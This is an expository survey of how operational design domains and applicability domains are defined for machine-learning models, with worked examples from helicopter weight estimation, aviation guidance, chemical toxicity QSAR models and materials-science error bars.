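Aircraft approach runways along a well-defined path, so the runway monitor could take its limits from a landing cone. For most components, engineers have to work out the limits themselves. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) do this for a neural network that estimates a helicopter's weight during takeoff.

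Helicopters have no weight sensor, so the usual way to estimate their weight is to add up the weights of the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and payload, using cautious values that overstate the total. A more accurate estimate would improve terrain warnings and show how much longer mechanical parts can stay in use.

The network uses 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power. It receives 25 readings of each at half-second intervals and returns a single weight. Its ODD is based on the helicopter's *flight envelope*, the range of conditions in which the helicopter may fly. Each parameter has a lower and an upper limit, and all 350 readings have to lie within them. Otherwise the component must output "validity=False".

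### Accuracy inside the limits

Nobody can write down the correct weight for every possible set of readings, so Valot and colleagues set two statistical requirements. They limit the mean absolute error to a share of the helicopter's maximum takeoff weight and set a minimum for R², the share of the variation in weight that the estimates explain.

| Measure | Required on test data | Result | Required for the whole ODD | Bound at 99% confidence |
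|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | below 3% | 1.9% | below 3.15% | below 2% |
| R² | above 80% | 84.9% | above 76% | above 82.8% |

The bounds in the last column come from resampling the 2,110 test cases 10,000 times. They hold for the whole ODD only if the test cases resemble future takeoffs. For a helicopter with a maximum weight of 10 tonnes, a mean error of 1.9% is 190 kg, or roughly two passengers. Neither requirement limits the largest error.

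Valot and colleagues also calculate that 1,811 test cases are enough to estimate the mean error to within 5% of its value. They give the standard deviation of the errors as 0.05. If this were a share of the maximum takeoff weight, they would need about 18,400 cases. The narrow bounds from resampling also imply a smaller spread than that. The 0.05 is therefore probably measured on the network's internal scale, which runs from 0 at the empty weight to 1 at the maximum.

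The paper reports no accuracy for takeoffs outside the ODD and does not say how many takeoffs would get "validity=False". Its results therefore support an error estimate inside the limits but do not show whether the network does worse outside them.

The flag can also miss an overloaded helicopter. The network's last layer keeps every estimate between the empty weight and the maximum takeoff weight, so the estimate would not exceed the maximum. Limits on the 14 inputs might not detect the overload either, because weight is not among them.

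A "False" flag may do little harm, since the crew can fall back on the cautious sum. But checking 350 readings could trigger the flag often. If each reading had a 0.01% chance of a sensor error that put it out of range, about 3.4% of takeoffs would lose their estimate.

### Engineering limits on measured quantities

Aircraft engineers already know most of the limits for a component like this one. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, describe how to derive an ODD from them:

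1. List the parameters that matter. They may concern the environment (temperature, wind), the operation (altitude, speed) or the health of the system (whether a sensor has failed).
2. Take the range of each parameter from the conditions in which the whole aircraft has to work, and keep the part that concerns this component.
3. Narrow the ranges where the model has too little data.

In their example, a component for the takeoff phase has to work at altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet and at speeds up to Mach 0.4. There are too few recorded takeoffs below sea level to train a model, so they restrict the model to 0 feet and above. The component must still recognise takeoffs from lower airfields and handle them another way. Valot and colleagues likewise allow for narrower limits where data are sparse or the model performs poorly, but they do not say where this applies for the helicopter.

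This method relies on aircraft engineers to set the ranges and on the model's developers to know the data, and either group can overlook something. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so the engineers must either exclude them or raise the limit. Kaakai and colleagues use *novelty* for inputs that are within all the listed limits but would be outside them if the engineers had listed one more parameter. Checking the listed parameters cannot detect such inputs.

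### Why separate limits admit untested combinations

Setting limits for each parameter separately can leave gaps, even if the list of parameters is complete. Suppose the limits are 0 to 6,000 metres for the helicopter's altitude and 0 to 100% for its engine power. Engines deliver less power in thin air, so in this invented example the highest recorded power falls linearly from 100% at sea level to 50% at 6,000 metres.

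A reading of 95% power at 4,800 metres is within both limits. But the highest power recorded at that altitude is 60%, so the developers have no evidence of the network's accuracy for such a reading. On a plot of power against altitude, the two limits form a rectangle. A triangle in one corner, covering a quarter of the rectangle, contains no recorded takeoffs.

The share of the space inside the limits that contains no recorded takeoffs grows with the number of parameters. If the 14 parameters formed seven independent pairs of this kind, each 75% filled, the recorded takeoffs would occupy only 0.75⁷, or about 13%, of the space. Setting limits for each parameter separately also allows impossible sequences, such as a speed that jumps from 0 to 90 metres per second and back every half second.

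Few real takeoffs would fall in these empty regions, because a working helicopter physically cannot reach most of them. The danger comes mainly from faults. A defective sensor could easily report 95% power at 4,800 metres, and the network would return a weight marked as valid.

Valot and colleagues allow rules that combine parameters, and engineers can use these to close part of the gap. Rejecting inputs with both altitude above 3,000 metres and power above 75% would remove half of the empty triangle. A sloping limit, power ≤ 100 − altitude/120, would remove all of it. An engineer can read this line off a plot of two parameters, but dependencies among 14 parameters are much harder to find by hand.

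### Limits inferred from collected data

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, let the recorded conditions determine the boundary. An obvious way to do this is to draw the smallest convex shape around all the data, but such a shape can include conditions that do not belong to the ODD. If all the recorded takeoffs come from coastal bases below 200 metres and mountain bases above 2,500 metres, the shape also covers everything in between. Their method follows the data more closely:

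1. Merge records that are practically identical, and treat each remaining record as an *anchor point*.
2. Give every anchor an affinity function, which equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. At a distance of *d* widths, the affinity is exp(−*d*²/2), or about 0.61 for one width and 0.01 for three.
3. Combine the affinities *a*₁, *a*₂, … at a new point into 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…. A point one width from each of two anchors gets 1 − 0.39², or about 0.85.
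4. If developers have examples that definitely lie outside the ODD, shrink the functions around nearby anchors until these examples score low enough.
5. Accept a new input if its combined affinity reaches a threshold. Set the threshold on held-out data so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of familiar inputs.

With reasonably narrow functions, this boundary would exclude 95% power at 4,800 metres even if nobody knew how altitude limits engine power. It would also exclude ordinary takeoffs at 1,500 metres if nobody had recorded any. The method cannot distinguish a dangerous gap in the data from one that arose because the operator has no base at that altitude.

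The number of records at an anchor does not affect the boundary either. Christensen and colleagues keep the counts as evidence of coverage, but one takeoff in unusual conditions extends the ODD as far as a thousand would. A single takeoff is not enough to estimate an error rate, so the boundary can admit inputs for which almost no data supports the uncertainty estimate. A faulty record can also extend the ODD.

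Christensen and colleagues describe the construction as free of expert knowledge, but people still choose which parameters to record, how finely to distinguish them, which examples are out of scope and how many familiar inputs the boundary may exclude. The method mainly removes the need to describe how the parameters depend on one another.

### Conditions that raise the risk

Boundaries can also be chosen by starting from possible accidents. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this for automated valet parking, in which a driver leaves the car at a drop-off area and it parks itself. The component is an object detector, and the car must not hit a pedestrian while moving.

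1. Draw a graph of the car's abilities. Abilities such as planning a path depend on simpler ones such as detecting an obstacle, which in turn depends on weather, lighting and the angle of the sun.
2. Choose a hazard, such as failing to detect an object, and list the events that lead to it or follow from it. A *fault tree* breaks each event down into its causes.
3. Identify the measurable conditions behind each event. Fog affects detection, for example, and a wet road affects braking.
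4. Divide each condition into ranges with physical units. Heavy rain begins at 0.77 cm an hour, and the densest class of fog has visibility below 60 metres.
5. Refine the limits with a decision tree trained on simulated drives, which can reveal unsafe situations inside the original limits.

During operation, a probabilistic model combines these conditions with the uncertainty from the detector and its data to estimate how likely the detector is to behave correctly.

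This method can find conditions that an accuracy test would miss. A wet road may not make the detector wrong more often, but it makes missing a pedestrian more dangerous because the car takes longer to stop. In that case, withholding the detector's output on wet roads would not lower its error rate. It would make more sense to keep the estimate and have the car drive more slowly or brake at a lower estimated risk.

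The refined limits in the paper show why experts need to check what a decision tree has learned. One rule places all speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD under certain conditions, while another places speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it under the same conditions if there is little rain. A car travelling at 60 km/h in little rain could therefore be classified as both inside and outside the ODD. The first rule was perhaps meant to apply only up to 56.64 km/h, but then a car could return to its ODD by accelerating. At higher speeds in heavy rain, the rules also place visibility below about 2,600 metres inside the ODD and better visibility outside it. The tree may have learned accidental patterns in the simulations.

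Safety engineers must supply the hazards and their causes, and specialists must know how each condition affects the sensors and brakes. The analysis can include only the accidents they think of. For the helicopter, they might ask what could make the weight estimate too low. They might then think of a load swinging from the cargo hook, which perhaps none of the 14 parameters records directly.

### How often each condition occurs

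Two sets of operating conditions can have the same boundary and very different error rates. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains why. A model that no longer learns always gives the same answer to the same input, so each input is either always right or always wrong. The probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ *w*(*x*) · P(*x*),

where *w*(*x*) is 1 if the model is wrong about input *x* and 0 if it is right, and P(*x*) is the probability that *x* occurs. Pai therefore considers the distribution of inputs a key part of defining the ODD. In his example, a component that warns pilots about "no entry" signs at airports may fail at most 0.0004 times per flight. He halves this on the assumption that an aircraft meets two signs per flight. On routes with four, the limit for each sign would have to be half as high again.

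*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates the problem with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one with the opposite mix measures 86%. At the actual ratio in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers could have found this figure by weighting their results for cats and dogs by that ratio.

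Wiesbrock's method extends such weighting to complex environments, with automatic train operation as the main example:

1. List everything the system may encounter, such as tracks, signals, road crossings, people and weather, together with the properties of each.
2. Estimate how often each property occurs on its own, for example the share of days with rain.
3. Describe the dependencies as functions, such as higher temperatures in summer. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of all the combinations.
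4. Draw test cases from this distribution, and calculate how many are necessary for the required accuracy and significance level.

By specifying dependencies as functions, the experts avoid filling in a table of probabilities for every combination, which would be unmanageable for a large environment.

Whether the network meets the helicopter's 3% requirement can depend on the mix of takeoff locations. In a hypothetical fleet, the mean error is 1.5% of the maximum takeoff weight at coastal bases and 3.5% at mountain bases. If 80% of takeoffs are coastal, the average is 1.9% and the network passes. A mountain rescue service with only 10% coastal takeoffs would have an average of 3.3%, which is above the limit even though all its takeoffs were inside the ODD.

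The method needs people who know the environment and reliable records of how often conditions occur. It does not directly determine whether a particular input is acceptable, because an unlikely combination may be safe. Representative tests also contain few examples of rare conditions, however dangerous those conditions are. A condition that occurs in 1 of 10,000 cases would appear about once in a test of 10,000 cases.

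### The same takeoffs under each method

The methods can disagree about the same helicopter. The table applies them to four imagined takeoffs.

| Takeoff | Separate engineering limits | Boundary from data | Hazard analysis | Probability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of 95% power at 4,800 m | accept | reject | reject only if an expert identified the combination | gives a probability near zero |
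| Ordinary takeoff at 1,500 m, with no data from that altitude | accept | reject | accept | shows that tests are missing |
| Legitimate condition with a single record | accept | accept | accept | shows whether more tests are needed |
| Load swinging from the hook | accept | accept | can identify it as something to measure | includes it only if an expert lists it |

The methods have different weaknesses, so engineers can combine them. Hazard analysis can help them choose which quantities to measure, and the aircraft's specification gives the outer limits. They can then check which combinations inside those limits have too little data. For each gap, they can collect more data or exclude the condition. Finally, they can use a probability model to weight the test results for a particular operator.

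Engineers may also exclude conditions in which the model performs poorly. If they use the test data to find these conditions, those data are no longer held out, and the measured error rate for the remaining cases will tend to be too low. They then need new test data to measure that error rate.

### What European aviation guidance requires

EASA (2024) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that can act on their own under a person's full oversight (Level 2). Among other things, the developer should:

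- define the parameters of the ODD and trace them to the operating conditions of the whole system;
- include requirements for monitoring the ODD and detecting out-of-distribution inputs during operation;
- have experts review whether the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies are correct and complete;
- pass on *derived requirements*, which arise during development and may not follow from higher-level ones, to those who assess the safety of the whole system;
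- check that the data are complete and representative with respect to the ODD.

"Validity=False" is a derived requirement of this kind. The safety assessment must determine what the terrain warning should do when it receives no valid weight.

EASA says that the permitted range of one parameter may depend on the value of another, so setting separate limits for each parameter is not always enough. It also allows the operational design domain (ODD) to be narrower than the system's operating conditions, and suggests that developers could stop refining the ODD once the model meets its performance requirements. This makes the choice of test data especially important.

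EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the ODD into small cells and counting the data points in each. For the helicopter, even splitting each of the 14 parameters in half gives 2¹⁴, or 16,384, cells. The 2,110 test cases would leave at least 87% of these empty, even without considering changes over time. Many cells may be physically impossible, but someone has to determine which ones are. EASA therefore expects extensive expert judgement as well as several methods.

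The completeness check is of little use if the ODD boundary comes from the same data, because any dataset looks complete when the ODD is drawn around it. Developers who use the method of Christensen and colleagues would have to compare the resulting ODD with the operating conditions of the whole aircraft to find out what is missing.

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center see a gap between these aims and practical methods. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, read the guidance as requiring proof that the ODD has no critical gaps. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that the guidance offers little help with defining the ODD.

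EASA initially accepts machine learning only below the two highest assurance levels in aviation, A and B. Valot and colleagues assume level C for their estimator. Their system also includes a separate detector for out-of-distribution inputs. The detector learns without labelled examples, which EASA initially accepts only at level D, so it could not have the same assurance level as the network it is supposed to protect. Explicit limits avoid this problem because engineers can write and test them as ordinary software.

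The concept paper is not binding law. In November 2025, EASA followed it with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the European Union's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026. In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA again asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain".

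### Conditions that nobody can fully specify

Engineers often use machine learning because they cannot describe a task completely, so it may seem inconsistent to then require a complete description of the conditions. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that some dependencies between parameters, such as those involving the weather, are almost impossible to define in advance, and that ODDs often end up incomplete. EASA itself says that nobody can codify every possible background in an image.

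This objection does not apply to the weight estimator, because engineers can specify the conditions in which the network may operate without knowing how to calculate the weight. Valot and colleagues use a network because they have no formula for calculating weight from the 14 parameters, but they know what the parameters are, and sensors measure all of them.

The objection is stronger for cameras. A runway detector's position limits don't specify which buildings, fields and shadows appear in the image. Developers can handle these details the same way as the faded stop signs, by including them in the test sample instead of setting limits on them. This works only if the sample is representative, which is difficult to show when nobody can list what it should contain.

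Developers can also correct the ODD later. EASA asks them to record data during operation and watch for changes in the environment. If the helicopter's weight estimates turn out to be worse with a swinging load, engineers can add a parameter for it or exclude such flights. But they will notice the errors only if they learn the helicopter's true weight after enough of these flights. Until they correct the ODD, the uncertainty estimate will be too low for takeoffs with a swinging load, and the validity flag will still be "True".

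## Chemical toxicity: limits set by similarity to known molecules

The helicopter's engineers could list 14 measured quantities and set limits on them. Toxicologists predicting whether a chemical is poisonous have no such list, because molecules can differ in thousands of ways. They usually set limits by comparing a new molecule with molecules whose effects they have already measured.

A *quantitative structure–activity relationship* (QSAR) model predicts a chemical's effect from its structure. Software converts the structure into *descriptors*, which are numbers such as the molecular weight, the count of chlorine atoms or logP, a measure of how much better the chemical dissolves in oil than in water. A learning algorithm then relates the descriptors to measured effects. Laboratories cannot test every chemical. Samanipour, O'Brien and colleagues (2022) cite estimates of 350,000 to 800,000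 environmentally relevant chemicals in *From Molecular Descriptors to Intrinsic Fish Toxicity of Chemicals*.

Under the validation principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), each QSAR model should have a defined applicability domain. Jeliazkova, Kochev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristics*, point out that the OECD's definition requires this domain to tell a user whether the model will predict a particular chemical's effect with a given reliability. Most methods instead measure the chemical's similarity to known molecules and assume that reliability follows from it. This assumption is reasonable, but it fails at *activity cliffs*, where two nearly identical molecules have very different effects.

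### Four ways to draw the domain

*Comprehensive Analysis of Applicability Domains of QSPR Models for Chemical Reactions* (Rakhimbekova, Madzhidov and colleagues, 2020) describes the main methods. Its models predict the properties of reactions, but most of the methods come from work on single molecules.

The simplest method, *descriptor ranges*, accepts a molecule if each descriptor lies between its lowest and highest values in the training set. Like the helicopter's separate limits, it allows untested combinations of ordinary values. *Fragment control* is a variant that rejects any molecule with a structural fragment not found in the training set.

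*Leverage* measures how far a molecule is from the centre of the training data, taking account of how the descriptors vary together:

*h* = *x*ᵀ(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*x*.

Here *x* holds the new molecule's descriptors, and *X* has one row of descriptors for each training molecule. The usual limit is 3(*M* + 1)/*N* for *M* descriptors and *N* training molecules. The leverages of the training molecules add up to *M*, so the limit is roughly three times their average. For example, with 100 training molecules and one descriptor with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, *h* is *x*²/100 and the limit is 0.06. The method then rejects molecules more than about 2.4 standard deviations from the mean.

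A limit on leverage excludes many of the empty regions that a separate range for each variable would include, but it assumes that the data have a single centre. If the training set consists of two groups of molecules with nothing between them, a molecule midway between the groups has low leverage and is accepted.

A third method measures the *distance to the nearest training molecule*, which does detect such a hole. The usual limit is the average distance between nearest neighbours in the training set plus half a standard deviation. This limit is strict, because if those distances are normally distributed, about 31% of the training molecules are farther than the limit from their nearest neighbour.

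The last method uses *disagreement among models* instead of the molecule's structure. A developer trains many models on different samples of the data and rejects a molecule if the models' predictions for it vary too much. But the models share most of their training data, so they can all make the same mistake.

### Applicability, reliability and decidability

These methods do not all check the same thing. Rakhimbekova and colleagues report a distinction by Hanser and colleagues between three conditions, all of which a prediction has to meet:

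- *Applicability*: the molecule comes from the same distribution as the training set.
- *Reliability*, in a narrower sense than usual: there are enough training data near the molecule.
- *Decidability*: the prediction itself is confident.

Descriptor ranges check applicability. Rakhimbekova and colleagues assign leverage and nearest-neighbour distance to reliability, and disagreement among models fits decidability best.

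One chemical in the fish study shows why the first condition is not enough. Samanipour and colleagues used 907 chemicals with a measured LC50, the concentration that kills half of the test fish within 96 hours. One of them, 1-hydroxypyridine-2-thione, has an LC50 of 0.95 micrograms per litre, which makes it highly toxic, but both of their models classified it as moderately toxic. Because it is one of the 907, it lies within that set's descriptor ranges. Samanipour and colleagues attribute the error to a lack of similar molecules and think the model needed at least four.

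A molecule at an activity cliff, where a small change in structure causes a large change in toxicity, can pass all three checks. It resembles the training data and has many close neighbours, and every model confidently but wrongly predicts that it behaves like those neighbours.

### Counting the withheld predictions

The *Ames test* uses bacteria to check whether a chemical causes mutations, a warning sign for cancer. According to *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals* (2025), the international guideline ICH M7 lets QSAR predictions replace this test for impurities if two models are used, one based on expert rules and one on statistics. Impurities are often unstable or present only in traces, so they can be hard to test when a prediction is withheld. If each model covered 90% of impurities and their gaps were independent, only 81% would get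 predictions from both.

Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences has organised two international challenges for such models. As Furuhama, Kitazawa and colleagues (2023) report in *Evaluation of QSAR models for predicting mutagenicity*, the first ran from 2014 to 2017 with about 12,000 chemicals, and the second from 2020 to 2022 with 1,589 new ones. About 85% of the chemicals were harmless in the Ames test, so a model that called everything harmless would be right about 85% of the time. The organisers therefore used *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of mutagens and the share of harmless chemicals that a model identifies correctly. Such a model would score 50% on this measure.

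Honma's 2020 review, *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship*, reports average balanced accuracies of 67.2%, 71.1% and 68.5% for the three phases of the first challenge. The best single result was 78.9%. But the teams could choose which chemicals to predict, so these figures are based on different sets of chemicals.

Uesawa (2024), in *Progress in Predicting Ames Test Outcomes from Chemical Structures*, re-evaluated 109 models from both challenges. Of these, 33 made a prediction for every chemical. Among the other 76, models with lower coverage tended to have higher balanced accuracy, but the correlation was only −0.29, so coverage accounted for about 8% of the variation. Uesawa used this trend to estimate each model's score at 100% coverage, and ranked the models by an index that combines balanced accuracy with two other measures.

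| Model | Challenge | Estimated balanced accuracy at 100% coverage | Rank by combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMI-STK1 | second | 76.9% | 1 |
| MMI-VOTE1 | second | 77.0% | 2 |
| MMI-STK2 | second | 72.0% | 3 |
| MMI-VOTE2 | second | 72.0% | 4 |
| BM_PHARMA v1.5.2.0 | first | 74.7% | 5 |
| Derek Nexus v4.2.0 | first | 72.2% | 6 |
| ChemTunes ToxGPS NIHS v2 | second | 74.8% | 14 |

No model exceeds 77.0% after the adjustment, so the model that had scored 78.9% must have withheld some predictions. It loses its lead when those predictions are counted. The top four models, all from Meiji Pharmaceutical University, where Uesawa works, did not use an applicability domain to withhold predictions.

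The ranking depends on the measure, and by balanced accuracy alone, MMI-STK2 and MMI-VOTE2 would drop to twelfth place or lower. Small differences also mean little, because the second challenge contained only 236 mutagens, which gives a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points. The two challenges also tested models on different chemicals.

Uesawa also estimates how much MMI-STK1 would improve if it withheld some predictions. Its F1 score, which combines the share of mutagens found with the share of mutagen predictions that are correct, would rise from 52.8% at full coverage to 59.2% at 90% coverage and 63.1% at 30% coverage. Uesawa concludes that withholding a tenth of the predictions could improve the model significantly.

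The first part of this gain is impossible. Uesawa's formula gives an F1 score of about 56.3% at 99% coverage, which would mean withholding 16 of the 1,589 predictions. Based on the model's published scores, it found about 167 mutagens, missed 69 and raised 230 false alarms. Even if all 16 withheld predictions had been errors, the F1 score would have reached only 54.2%. The formula exaggerates the effect near 100% coverage because Uesawa fitted it without the models that made predictions for every chemical, and because it stretches the coverage scale at that end.

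A trend across models also cannot show how restricting any one model to its domain affects its accuracy, because teams that withheld more predictions may have built better models. A direct test would compare each model's score on all the chemicals with its score on those inside its domain.

### One inventory, three boundaries

The choice of descriptors can matter more than the choice of method. Samanipour and colleagues used three sets of descriptors to calculate leverage for 31,722 entries from an inventory kept by NORMAN, a network that monitors environmental pollutants.

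| Descriptors | Number | Entries inside the domain | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that they calculated and kept | 2,036 | 585 | 1.8% |
| Those used by a model that predicts toxicity categories | 230 | about 27,000 | 85% |
| Those used by a regression model that predicts the LC50 | nine (eight elsewhere in the article) | about 31,000 | 98% |

All the entries had already passed the domain check of an older model with six descriptors, so by that boundary the coverage was 100%.

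Using fewer descriptors makes it harder to detect that a molecule is unusual. The regression model relies heavily on logP, so a new molecule with an ordinary logP can appear similar to the training set even if it contains a reactive group unlike anything in that set. That group may poison fish in a way the training data don't cover. The model's domain is therefore larger partly because its descriptors miss these differences. Such a molecule is a chemical example of the *novelty* that Kaakai and colleagues describe for aircraft.

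The study's own figures show that being inside a model's domain can be a weak guarantee of a correct prediction. The older model and the new category model agreed on the toxicity category of only 37% of chemicals. If this comparison covers the whole inventory, as it appears to, they disagreed on about 20,000 chemicals. At least 15,000 of those were inside both models' domains, and at least one model must be wrong about each of them.

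Samanipour and colleagues recommend the strictest boundary, but they did not measure whether errors are larger outside it. Testing this would require measured toxicities for chemicals that only the wider domains accept. Many of the 2,036 descriptors may also be unrelated to toxicity in fish, in which case the strict boundary rejects molecules for irrelevant differences. About 100 entries in the inventory were among the 907 chemicals with measured toxicity, so they don't need predictions. If all of them fell inside the strict boundary, they made up about a sixth of the 585 entries there.

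The figure of 585 is doubtful because there are more descriptors than training molecules, so *X*ᵀ*X* has no inverse and the leverage formula does not work as written. The usual substitute for the inverse ignores any directions in which the training molecules do not vary, even though those are the directions in which a new molecule could be most unusual. Samanipour and colleagues do not explain how they dealt with this.

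### Models without a domain

Many developers do not explicitly define their model's applicability domain. Evangelista and Papa (2025), in *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, examined 86 models from 30 papers published between 2010 and 2024, all predicting whether chemicals interfere with thyroid hormones. The domain was not explicitly defined for 32 of them (37%). Among the rest, leverage was the most common method for defining it.

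Some of the 32 have an obvious limit anyway. For instance, two models were trained on 22 polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a family of industrial pollutants, and their developers applied them only to other PCBs. A user cannot guess the limit this way for a model trained on a mixture of drugs, pesticides and industrial chemicals.

Developers were much more careful about measuring accuracy, testing 83 of the 86 models on chemicals held back from training. Many users therefore know how often a model was right, but not which chemicals they can expect the same accuracy for.

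### Intervals instead of a similarity rule

Jeliazkova and colleagues propose replacing the verdict "inside" or "outside" with a range that grows wider for less predictable molecules. They applied conformal prediction, which sets the width of a range from errors on held-out cases, to more than 100 models in VEGA, a free software platform. For models that predict a number, the adaptive version works as follows:

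1. Take VEGA's predictions as they are, without retraining the models.
2. Train a second model to predict the size of VEGA's error from the fragments in a molecule. Call its output σ.
3. For each calibration molecule, divide the actual error by σ. Find the value *q* that about 90% of these ratios do not exceed.
4. For a new molecule, report the prediction plus or minus *q*·σ.

If *q* is 2, a molecule with a σ of 0.3 gets a range of ±0.6, and one with a σ of 0.9 gets ±1.8. For models that predict a category, a similar procedure produces a set of possible categories. The fish-toxicity model put 2,3,4-trichloroaniline in the most toxic class, although it belongs in the second. Its set contained both classes, so a regulator would still have known that the chemical was dangerous.

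For all but one of the numerical models, the ranges contained between 85% and 95% of the true values, against a target of 90%. Jeliazkova and colleagues also compared the ranges with VEGA's domain index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines similarity with other checks. The ranges contained 88.8% of the true values where the index was low and 99.2% where it was high. The researchers take this as evidence that the ranges remain valid for molecules outside the usual domain.

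These percentages are probably too favourable because they include molecules from the training sets, on which the models make smaller errors than on new ones. For models without a test set, VEGA's developers had used even the calibration molecules to build the model, so the resulting ranges are likely to be too narrow for new chemicals.

A much larger application of the method then covered about 500,000 chemicals from a US Environmental Protection Agency inventory. Only 1.8% of the numerical predictions had a high domain index, so a user who accepted only those would have very few predictions to use. Conformal prediction also gives a range for the rest. On average, the ranges were 26% as wide as the span of the training values where the index was high, and 47% as wide where it was very low.

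Jeliazkova and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation between index and width, but they calculated it from four group averages, which would decrease steadily by chance one time in 24. The median correlation for individual models on VEGA's own data is more informative. It is −0.33, so similarity explains only part of the expected error.

Two examples show how a user who relied on the index would have kept a useless prediction and discarded a fairly good one. For the herbicide trifluralin, the index was 1.0, the best possible value, but the range for the dose that causes no liver damage ran from 0.89 to 3.30 on a logarithmic scale, so the highest plausible dose was more than 250 times the lowest. For *N*-nitrosodiethylamine, the index was only 0.4, but the range for its tendency to evaporate from water was narrow, and the measured value fell just 0.05 outside it.

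### Does a boundary remain necessary?

For molecules from the same population as the calibration molecules, predicted ranges can replace a fixed similarity threshold, and the acceptable uncertainty then depends on the decision being made. For example, regulators treat a chemical as accumulating in living things if the logarithm of its bioconcentration factor is above 3. A range from −0.5 to 2.5 is enough to classify a chemical as not accumulating, even though it is much wider than a range from 2.8 to 3.2, which includes 3 and so leaves the classification uncertain.

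The guarantee requires exchangeability, so it does not hold outside that population. About half of the predictions for the large inventory had an index below 0.5, which suggests that many of its chemicals differ from the calibration molecules. Jeliazkova and colleagues expect wider ranges to signal such differences, but the ranges depend on the second model, which is also a QSAR model. It consists of decision trees, so it cannot respond to a fragment that was absent from its training molecules. A molecule with a new reactive group may therefore get almost the same range as one without it, whereas fragment control would reject the molecule.

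Jeliazkova and colleagues call the method "complementary to rather than a replacement for" the applicability domain and suggest using existing domain measures as σ. A developer could first reject molecules with unknown fragments and then give ranges for the rest.

Jeliazkova and colleagues had no measured values for the large inventory, so it remains unknown whether the ranges hold there. Testing a random sample of 300 of its chemicals for one property would show how often the model's ranges for that property contain the measured value, to within about 3.5 percentage points. Testing another 300 chemicals with a very low index would show whether the ranges also hold where users most need them.

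## Materials and engineering: where error bars stop being right

Materials scientists and engineers have measured values, which the large chemical inventory lacks, and have used them to test error bars far from the training data. Predictions usually get worse on unfamiliar inputs, but that does little harm if the error bars grow by the right amount. A separate boundary is needed only if the error bars also become wrong.

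### Density of the training data

Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, measure how unfamiliar a material is by *kernel density estimation*. The method places a small hill, called a kernel, on every training material in the space of features and adds up the hills. The total height at a new material's position shows how many training materials are nearby. They convert the height into a dissimilarity *d*:

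*d* = 1 − (density at the new material) / (highest density at any training material).

*d* is 0 when the new material lies in the most crowded part of the training data, and 1 when it lies outside the hill around every training material. This is possible because each hill ends at a fixed distance.

Density and the distance to the nearest neighbour can both reveal a gap between two groups of materials, but only density distinguishes a material near one isolated training case from a material near many.

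### Bad predictions and bad error bars

Schultz and colleagues used ensembles, such as random forests. The prediction is the average of the members' predictions, and the error bar is their standard deviation, rescaled to match errors on held-out data. They defined "out of domain" in several ways, two of which allow a comparison between predictions and error bars.

By the first definition, a group of materials is out of domain if the model's root mean square error is at least as large as the standard deviation of the property. The model then does no better than one that always predicts the average.

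The second definition concerns only the error bars. For each material, divide the error by the error bar to get *z*. If the error bars are right, the *z* values should follow a standard normal distribution. The *miscalibration area* measures how far they depart from it:

area = ∫ |*O*(*z*) − Φ(*z*)| d*z*,

where *O* is the cumulative distribution of the observed values and Φ is that of the standard normal. This is the Wasserstein distance that SafeML also offers. If the errors are normally distributed but twice as large as the error bars imply, the area is about 0.80. If they are half as large, it is about 0.40, so the measure penalises excessive caution too.

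The cutoff is the area for a naive model that always predicts the average and gives the property's standard deviation as its error bar. This cutoff was between 0.2 and 0.3 in the study. An area of 0.25 corresponds to errors about 31% larger or smaller than the error bars imply.

This cutoff is harder to meet than the one for predictions. The naive model predicts badly, but its error bars are nearly right by construction, so another model can easily predict better and still have worse error bars.

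### Choosing the cutoff for density

The procedure for finding the boundary is the same for both definitions:

1. Hold out some of the data, either at random or as a whole cluster of similar materials. The clusters supply unfamiliar cases.
2. Train the model on the rest, and calculate *d* and the prediction error for every held-out material.
3. Sort the held-out materials into about ten groups by *d*, and label each group as in or out of domain.
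4. Try different cutoffs for *d*. For each one, calculate the *precision* (the share of accepted materials that are in domain) and the *recall* (the share of in-domain materials that the cutoff accepts).
5. Keep the cutoff with the highest F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two).

For a new material, a user needs only its *d*, not its true property.

Schultz and colleagues tested random forests and ensembles of neural networks, support vector machines and linear models on five datasets. Four covered diffusion of impurities in metals (408 cases), embrittlement of reactor steel (2,049), strength of steel (312) and superconducting temperature (6,252). The fifth was an artificial dataset calculated from a formula.

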